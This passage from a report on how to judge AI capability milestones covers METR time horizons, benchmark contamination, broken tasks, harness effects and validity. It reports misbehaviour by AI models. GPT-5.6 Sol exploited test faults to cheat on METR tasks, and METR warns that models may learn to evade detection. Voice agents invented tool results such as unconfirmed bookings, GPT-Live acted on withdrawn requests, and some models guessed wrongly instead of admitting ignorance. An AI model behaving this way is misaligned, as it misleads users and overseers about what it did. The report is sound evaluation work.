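Users gain less from giving Opus 4.5 shorter tasks than Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, implies. On the logistic curve, halving the length of a task at the model's 50% horizon raises the success rate to about 60%, compared with 71% under Ord's formula. Doubling the length lowers it to 40%, compared with 25% under the formula.

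Researchers still dispute why the curve is so flat. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the failure rate rise or fall over time. The fitted rate fell as tasks went on for every model he tested, and fell faster for people. This persuaded Ord to drop his hypothesis, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a half-life. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5's unusually wide gap, because Hamilton estimated that its failure rate falls about as fast as other models' rates do.

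Zhao's preprint of November 2026 challenges the inference. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. The tasks that an agent fails early are mostly the hard ones, so the average rate over the whole set appears to fall even though no individual rate does. Zhao shows that this explanation can produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less. Opus 4.5, at 0.09, is well within that range. (Ord had mentioned the possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

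Repeated runs can help by showing how much success depends on the task. For the five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao found evidence against a falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In METR's revised data, the result depended on how the human times were obtained. Still, GPT-5 always completes some tasks and never completes others, which suggests that differences between tasks account for much of the flatness.

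Neither explanation gives a trustworthy 99% horizon. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the available data about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 20, which leaves such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

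A milestone can require repeated success instead of a very high success rate. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's runs to calculate the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average, the ordinary 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. If Opus 4.5 followed this average, its four-out-of-four horizon would be about two hours.

### Limits of the horizon

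The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. On the enlarged set, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). On the original set, the interval had run from less than two hours to more than 21 hours.

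When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the length of the longest tasks tested, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". A milestone that required a 40-hour horizon on that suite would therefore be impossible to judge.

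METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but staff judgments are harder for outsiders to repeat than automatic scoring.

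Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in a model's success on short tasks could therefore move its 80% horizon a long way within that range, which is a reason for caution about Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

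Most importantly for assistants, the January set consists mainly of self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks that a program can score. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His comparison counts more against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to infer that an assistant with a five-hour software horizon can do five hours of office work.

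### Error bars on a pass

Simpler tests also have uncertain results. The best GAIA entry, from June 2026, scored 93.36% on the withheld questions, compared with a human score of 92%. The 2023 paper lists 300 withheld questions, but the score corresponds to 281 correct answers out of 301 (466 questions in total minus the 165 public ones).

If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

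p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 281/301 and n = 301, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 90.5% to 96.2%, which includes 92%. A system with a true success rate of 92% would get 281 or more right about one time in five. The chance can be higher on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which counts only the best run.

Whether the entry beat 92% depends on the wording of the milestone. If it required correct answers to at least 92% of these particular questions, the pass mark was 277 and the entry passed. If it required a success rate above 92% on questions of this kind, the result is too close to tell. With 301 questions, an entry would need about 285 right answers for the whole interval to lie above 92%. A system that kept scoring 93.36% would need about 1,300 questions to do the same. Both figures treat the human score as exact, although it also comes from a limited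 number of people.

The same problem affects the family-trip milestone, which requires 80 acceptable plans out of 100. With exactly 80, the confidence interval runs from 72% to 88%. The milestone should either treat the count of 80 as final, which is simple, or require the lower end of the interval to reach a stated rate, which would mean paying for more trips.

### Cost and time limits

A budget can change which system passes. *GAIA Benchmark*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, records what it cost to run each system on all 165 public questions. The four systems below ran in the same harness and use models from 2025 or earlier.

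| Model and thinking setting | Correct answers | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high | 107 | 64.85% | $666 | $6.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 106 | 64.24% | $122 | $1.16 |
| o4-mini, low | 96 | 58.18% | $73 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60 | 36.36% | $5 | $0.08 |

With no cost limit, Opus 4 scores highest by one question, at an extra cost of $543. Under a $500 limit, Sonnet scores highest. Under a $100 limit, o4-mini does, and a milestone with a 60% pass mark would not be met. Each result comes from a single run, so the one-question lead doesn't show that Opus 4 is more capable, but the cost difference is large enough to matter.

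A sensible limit on the cost of each success, including the time spent checking, is what the user would otherwise pay a person to do the task. Suppose the model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and someone paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each attempt. Each attempt then costs $12. A success takes two attempts on average, so it costs $24, compared with $4 if only the price of the model is counted.

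The time limit should reflect when the user needs the result. Both limits should cover all the attempts together, or a developer could run twenty copies of an assistant in parallel and submit the best result.

### From the harm of an error to the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on what an error costs. Let V be the value of a success to the user, after paying for the assistant, and H the loss from an error. Delegating the task is worthwhile on average only if pV is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that

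p > H / (H + V)

The examples below use made-up amounts. The last column gives the number of test tasks an assistant would have to complete without error to show, with 95% confidence, that it exceeds the mark.

| Task | V | H | Pass mark | Error-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email that the user reads before sending | $5 | $2 | 29% | 3 |
| Book a hotel without confirmation | $20 | $400 | 95.2% | 62 |
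| Pay a supplier's invoice without confirmation | $20 | $10,000 | 99.8% | 1,500 |

The email needs the lowest pass mark because the user will catch most mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from agents that act alone, and note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews their work. For a project with many steps, the pass mark should apply to the whole project, because a 95% success rate on each step could leave most projects unfinished.

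Average success rates are not useful when a single error could be ruinous or irreversible. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no affordable set of office tasks could demonstrate an error rate close to that. For actions such as emptying a bank account or deleting a company's records, the milestone should require the assistant to get the user's approval first, and a single unapproved action should fail the whole test.

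## Checking that a pass was earned

A system can reach even a well-chosen pass mark for the wrong reasons. Before accepting an announced pass, a judge should check whether the answers had leaked, whether the tasks were sound, and how much of the score came from the harness. The judge should also check for cheating and whether the test measures the competence named in the milestone.

### Leaked answers and broken tasks

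Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers are in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites, as they do in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task gives the model a bug report from an open-source project and the code from before the developers fixed the bug. The model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see, but the developers' own fix is public and may be in the model's training data.

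OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether models had seen these fixes. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so nobody can subtract the effect from past scores. GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks would be worth about 6 percentage points, which hints at the size of the effect.

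Faulty tests can make a programming task almost impossible. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one case, the tests pass only if the fix includes a function with a particular name, which does not appear in the bug report. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room to show progress.

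OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, put the number at 200. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

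A system that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix, but that was the engineers' most common label for only about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults. The system may have solved some of these tasks despite their faults, but it probably passed others through lucky guesses about the hidden tests or knowledge of the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions.

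Auditing only the tasks that models fail tends to push scores up, because it finds tests that are too strict and misses those that are too lenient. A judge should also audit a random sample of passes.

Expert review doesn't guarantee sound tasks either. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, reviewed a random sample again and estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, in total 42% of the original 350. These included 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier. If the official answers to all 19 were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem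 correctly would have scored 62% on that tier.

FrontierMath also shows why a judge should ask who has seen the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and has the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch holds back. OpenAI now reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier. OpenAI's access to the solutions is not evidence that it trained on them, but a judge should ask for a separate score on questions that OpenAI has never seen.

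### What the harness contributed

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows three of them.

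| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. An earlier test shows why it distrusts elaborate harnesses. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made by hand for the purpose, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill apparently came from the people who wrote the harness.

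OpenAI had argued the opposite in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI's products do neither. When its researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

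OpenAI has the better argument if the milestone is about what people can do with a current product. The Provider Adapter gives the model no strategy for the games, so ARC Prize's experience with the handmade harness isn't a good reason to reject the adapter. Few people would test a human player by wiping their memory after each move, which also supports OpenAI's argument.

The Standard harness is still better for measuring progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which makes the gain 55 points rather than 92. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built.

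Scores depend on both how many games the player solves and how many moves it needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, even though ARC Prize says that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

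### Cheating

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task as intended. The estimated 50% horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts.

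| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But if a milestone had required a horizon of 12 hours, which is within the range where METR trusts its tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would have narrowly missed it under the usual rule and passed easily under the other two. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

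A milestone about delegating work should count cheating as failure, because the user asked for a solution and didn't get one. This can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It would also inflate the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

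A better remedy is to fix the faults, state the rules clearly and rerun the affected tasks, counting any further cheating as failure. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the judge should use the same wording for every system.

The judge can count only the cheating that somebody detects. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot, and the judge should ask for the same access. METR warns that if future models show much less cheating, they may have learned to avoid detection. A log with no visible cheating is therefore weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model against the same kind of monitoring.

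### Whether the test measures the competence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Nobody can measure an AI model's "reasoning" directly either.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a test is valid, as the family-trip milestone can illustrate. Content validity means that the tasks cover the important parts of the competence, so a test with no bookings would be incomplete. Predictive validity means that the scores predict later results, such as how many families miss a connection. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other tests of trip planning. Discriminant validity means that they agree less well with tests of something else, such as writing attractive prose.

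For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

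The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Still, missing statistics are fairly easy to spot, so the 16.0% figure is unlikely to be badly wrong.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of a test whose results can be overinterpreted. Its designers described it as a way to probe informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model may fail because it multiplied wrongly. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they interpret it as a test of logical reasoning.

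A more radical objection is that no benchmark could show general intelligence. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that inferring intelligence from a pass commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An intelligent system would pass, but a system that passes isn't necessarily intelligent, because it could have memorised the answers or used a method that works only on that test. He adds that benchmarks cover a narrow range of abilities and contain only questions with known answers, whereas general intelligence includes coming up with ideas that nobody anticipated.

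Roitblat is right that a pass can't prove general intelligence, but it can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely a system without the competence would be to pass:

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass if competent) / P(pass if not competent)

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A judge starts with even odds that a system is competent and thinks a competent system would pass 90% of the time. On a public test, an incompetent system might pass 60% of the time because it has seen the answers. A pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, raising the probability of competence to 60%. On new, hidden tasks, an incompetent system might pass 5% of the time. A pass on these tasks multiplies the odds by 18, raising the probability to about 95%.

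Hidden test sets, which Bean and colleagues recommend, help in this way as long as they stay hidden. New tasks also help, even when they are public. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, announced in September 2026, consists of 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved that August, so no model can have memorised the solutions. Systems must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step. Epoch AI cautions that some of the problem statements may contain errors, because AI translated 18 of them into Lean and Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts.

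This benchmark addresses Roitblat's complaint about known solutions, at least for mathematics, but not his point about badly defined problems, where much of the work is deciding what the problem is. A program can check a proof, but not whether an assistant has sensibly interpreted a client's vague request. People can judge that, but it costs more, as in tests like the Remote Labor Index.

Agreement among different kinds of test is evidence that a pass was earned, because a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the ideas of convergent and discriminant validity to collections of benchmarks. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish mathematics from other abilities. Two benchmarks built from the same leaked exam would also agree,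 so the tests need different sources and scoring methods.

A model sometimes does better on one kind of test than on another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than one would expect from their overall scores. A milestone for a general-purpose assistant should therefore require a pass in each area it names, because an average can hide a weak area.

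Roitblat accepts that benchmarks are appropriate when the task itself is the goal, such as reading medical scans correctly. Most assistant milestones are of this kind. For example, a family that wants a good holiday doesn't need to know whether the assistant that planned it is generally intelligent.

### Handling an announced pass

The judge should first ask the developer for everything needed to repeat the test, including the exact model version, the harness and its settings, the cost, and the logs of all attempts, successful or failed. The developer should also report what it did to look for the test's questions in its training data, and explain any changes to published figures. TNW cites a *Fortune* investigation that found OpenAI had altered five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication. The published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn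 Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores often shift just before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to say what changed.

An organisation with no stake in the result should then rerun the test. It should start by reproducing the developer's figure on the original tasks, so that a later difference can't be blamed on a faulty set-up. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports doing this with GPT-5.4. The organisation should then use tasks the developer has never seen. ARC Prize similarly counts a score as verified only if it comes from its own official process on a hidden set.

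The judge's contract should allow it to publish a failure without the developer's approval. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

If some tasks are broken, the judge should work out whether they could change the verdict. Suppose an assistant attempts the 100 family trips, with a pass mark of 80, and reviewers find that six requests are self-contradictory. The reviewers must identify these without knowing which plans failed. If the assistant passed 82 of the 94 sound requests, it has reached the mark regardless of the other six. If it passed 77, the judge should draw six replacements from the sealed spares, and the assistant needs to pass at least three.

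| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Met | The rerun reaches the pass mark under the written conditions, on unseen tasks, with cheating counted as failure. |
| Not met | The deadline passes without a successful rerun, or the developer refuses to provide the system and logs. |
| Void | The test has disappeared or too many tasks are broken, and nobody can supply a fair substitute. |

A failed rerun before the deadline leaves the milestone open, because a later system may pass. If a rerun with the same version of the system confirms the result, the judge should date the milestone to the original run, so that delays in judging don't make progress look slower.

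The judge should also mark a milestone void if two reasonable readings of its wording lead to opposite verdicts, because choosing a reading after seeing the results would amount to choosing the verdict. For example, "An AI system scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify a harness, and Astra passes in one harness but fails in the other.

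## How present assistants compare with those of fiction

The eight tests drawn from fiction have no pass marks, so deciding whether an assistant passes takes some judgement. Here an assistant meets a requirement if it does about as well as a competent human assistant on a published test that resembles the fictional one. It partly meets the requirement if it does so only under easier conditions or for only part of the job. Most of the measurements are of models that developers use through an API, and a finished product can do better or worse.

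### Spoken conversation

A full-duplex voice assistant listens while it speaks, so the user can interrupt it. OpenAI put such a model, GPT-Live, into ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

The best test of whether these systems get anything done is *τ-Voice* (2026), by Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, most of whom work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The test has 278 calls to a shop, an airline or a phone company. In one, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. In the realistic version, the simulated callers have various accents and a poor line with background noise. They cough, interrupt, and say "hold on" to somebody else in the room. After each call, a program checks whether the company's database contains the right changes.

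In March 2026, three companies' voice models completed 26–38% of tasks on realistic calls, and 31–51% when the caller had a clear American accent and never interrupted. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the same tasks. Accents lowered the voice models' scores the most, but the effect varied widely. They reduced xAI's score on clear calls by 38% and barely changed Google's.

Those scores are already out of date. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports 67% for a newer xAI model in April. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sierra's leaderboard listed GPT-Live at 84.7% on the English tasks by 30 October. That matches GPT-5's text score, but GPT-Live hands difficult reasoning to a separate text model. For the customer-service tasks, that model was GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The improvement since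 April may therefore come as much from the text model as from better listening.

Timing is a separate problem. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems on the same recorded speech. To pass, a system had to wait through a 1.5-second pause mid-sentence, start its answer promptly once the user finished, and stop when interrupted, among other things. GPT-Live did best, passing 86% of the timing items.

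However, the researchers measured this where the user hears the reply, after about 1.5 seconds of network delay. By the clock on GPT-Live's server, the score was only 56%. The model had started talking during 28 of the 30 pauses, and the delay pushed most of those false starts past the end of the pause. With a faster connection, users would hear the same model interrupt more. The test is strict, since it fails any reply that starts more than 0.05 seconds early and people typically start about 0.15 seconds before the other person finishes, but that doesn't explain why the model talked during nearly every pause.

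*Joi-Bench-Task* tested how assistants respond when users change their minds. A simulated user made five requests and then, while the tools were still running, moved one to the front, withdrew one or added a sixth. GPT Realtime 1.5, an older OpenAI model, did best, reporting every result it should have in 75–80% of cases, depending on the kind of change. The paper's headline figure is 55%, apparently because it counts a scenario as a success only if the model handled all three changes.

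The assistants differed more when the user interrupted with a question. Both answered it, but GPT-Live went back to its report in 90% of cases and left out 7% of the information. GPT Realtime 2 never went back, and the user missed 80% of the report.

Present assistants partly meet the requirement. They can handle the two-word orders of the Enterprise crew and a fairly complicated phone call. But these tests used only synthetic callers, and the two that focus on timing and interruptions used clean audio. Assistants could do noticeably worse with untrained people in a noisy room, or better if people adapt to them.

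### Correct answers and admitted ignorance

Most question sets reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and "I don't know" scores nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means a model is wrong as often as it is right.

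In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score rose to 33 by April 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

That is fast progress, but most of it seems to come from models knowing more. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its score of 43 points implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined only about 9%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly three times in four rather than declining. The Enterprise computer told Dr Crusher that the information was not available, whereas Fable would more often have made up an answer.

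A model can easily avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, but too much declining makes it useless. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it failed to get right, at 1%. The sketched test therefore counts right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately.

Tests on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, show the same trade-off. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) plotted leading models and found none that answered most of the questions with few false answers. The paper conjectures that language models cannot tell their own errors from their knowledge. *Jais 3* (November 2026), which introduced a family of Arabic-centred models, reported that two of three frontier models guessed at almost every question they couldn't answer, while the Jais models mostly abstained. This comparison,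 made by the Jais models' own developer, suggests that developers can train a model to abstain, but the conjecture is about whether a model can abstain without also withholding correct answers.

The problem also occurs in ordinary conversation. In *InteractionBench*, a user who had been planning a shopping trip might ask which shop to go to without having named one. The seven systems gave an acceptable reply, such as admitting that they hadn't been told, to only 40% of questions like this. Three of the seven are small open models that did badly on nearly everything, so the figure understates how well the commercial products did.

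The strongest independent evidence on the products people use is about news. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of those broadcasters, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% contained major factual errors. In a like-for-like comparison at the BBC, the share of problematic answers fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. Gemini did worst in that comparison, according to EBU, with problems in about half of its answers.

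The study is a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models it covered. It didn't include Siri or Amazon's Alexa+. The OECD placed Siri at level 2 of 5 for language and the models behind ChatGPT at level 3, but those ratings date from the time of GPT-4o.

This requirement is also partly met. Present assistants know a great deal, and they are poor at saying when they don't.

### Errands across other people's software

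GPT-Live's 84.7% on customer-service calls does not show that it can run errands, because each call concerns a single company that has given the assistant tools for its own database. The assistants in *Knowledge Navigator* and *Her* deal with organisations that have made no such arrangements. OSWorld 2.0 showed that agents do much worse when they have to work through ordinary desktop software and websites.

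*Joi-Bench-Task* gives another reason to be cautious when an assistant says it has done something. After the user changed a request, Grok Voice and Gemini Live repeatedly made up results for other tools, sometimes before those tools had finished running. A user could therefore be told that a restaurant table was booked when it wasn't. The five agents tested also left out more when they had more requests to handle. On average, they reported everything in 80% of cases with five fixed requests, but in only 59% when the user added a sixth partway through.

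Present assistants partly match those of fiction. They can run many errands inside one cooperating company's systems, but they can't yet be left to run errands across several companies that don't cooperate.

### Memory over months

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. If a user's whole history fits in the window, the model can reread it whenever it needs a fact instead of remembering the fact, much as Samantha read Theodore's email in the film *Her*.

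LoCoMo, one of the best-known memory tests, consists of questions about conversations spread over as many as 35 sessions. *Chronos* (2026) reviews criticisms that most of the sessions fit into a modern context window and that the test doesn't cover whether a system updates a fact the user has corrected. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) cites a finding that simple operations on saved files scored 74% on LoCoMo, as good as or better than elaborate memory systems. A high score on LoCoMo is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has any of Samantha's abilities.

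Newer benchmarks come closer to meeting the requirement. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tests ten abilities, including putting events in order, resolving contradictions, and declining to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the evidence. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), includes questions that draw on several sessions and penalizes systems for relying on anything the user has since taken back.

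Both supply a prepared history, so a system processes months of conversation without any months passing. In real use, the company may change the model or its memory settings during those months, and one careless update can wipe out what the assistant had stored. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 had a similar effect on a small scale. People also mention things in passing months before anyone could know that they would matter.

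Assistants lose track even within one conversation. The commercial systems in *InteractionBench* passed between 67% and 88% of questions that depended on information from the previous twenty or so turns, although many of GPT-Realtime's failures were silences rather than wrong answers. This test is too short to show much about how well assistants keep track over months. The requirement specifies a real user over a period of months, so the verdict is "not measured".

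### Acting unasked

An assistant that volunteers help can fail by missing the right moment, interrupting needlessly, or doing the wrong thing. *HALO* (2026) tests for all three failures. The agent searches the user's messages and files for a need that nobody has mentioned, such as a risk or a blocked task, and decides whether to step in, when, and how much to do. Twenty expert annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 scenarios. They found 73% of the best model's responses acceptable, compared with 57% of the best open model's.

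Choosing the moment is harder when the assistant watches events as they happen. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested systems that watched video and had to speak up at the right points. The best one scored 42% on F1, a measure that falls when a system misses a moment or speaks at the wrong one, even though the researchers had told it what kind of help to give. However, it made only about one badly timed remark every 25 minutes.

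*ProactBench* (2026) found that this ability doesn't simply follow from general capability. It tested 16 models on 624 moments of three types, and they did reasonably well on two. On the third, called "recovery", no model passed more than 37% of the moments, and scores were only weakly related to how well the models reasoned or wrote code. The paper attributes the failure to the models' default behaviour rather than to a limit on what they can do. If so, developers could fix it with training, but more capable models won't necessarily do better. The evidence is fairly weak, because a language model scored the responses and agreed only moderately with other models on individual cases.

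The voice tests found both missed corrections and unrequested ones. One task in *InteractionBench* required the system to correct a learner's grammar while the learner was still talking, and all seven systems failed all ten items. Yet in an unrelated test, GPT-Live, on its server's clock, sometimes used a pause to say things like "You don't need a comma". The researchers had instructed GPT-Live to correct grammar on request, which may have encouraged this, but the user had made no request.

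A good milestone would record both how often an assistant offers help and how often the offer is welcome. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) does this with a simulated user who can reject proposals. An assistant that makes many proposals but has few accepted is too eager, and its success rate alone might not reveal this.

Present assistants partly meet this requirement. They could give a warning like HAL's about the antenna, because it concerned a specific fault in a system that HAL was already monitoring. They are less reliable at sensing what a person would like, as Samantha does.

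### Long projects and authorisation

JARVIS had an easier job than it seems, because Stark had already approved a complete design. The sketched test requires a project that would take a skilled person weeks, and general-purpose assistants do not meet that requirement. METR's time horizons don't show whether any model can complete projects that long, because they mostly cover software tasks and become unreliable well below that length. Outside software, the best agent in July 2026 still failed most projects in the Remote Labor Index, although most of those are far shorter.

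To keep to what the user authorised, an assistant must notice when the user withdraws a request. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, GPT-Live still reported the result of a withdrawn request in 12 of 20 cases, while the other four agents did so in one to three. With so few cases, GPT-Live's true rate of dropping withdrawn requests could be from about 22% to 61%, but it is clearly worse at this than the others. It is also the best of the five at handling interruptions. An unwanted weather forecast does no harm, but a user who cancels a purchase would want the cancellation to work every time.

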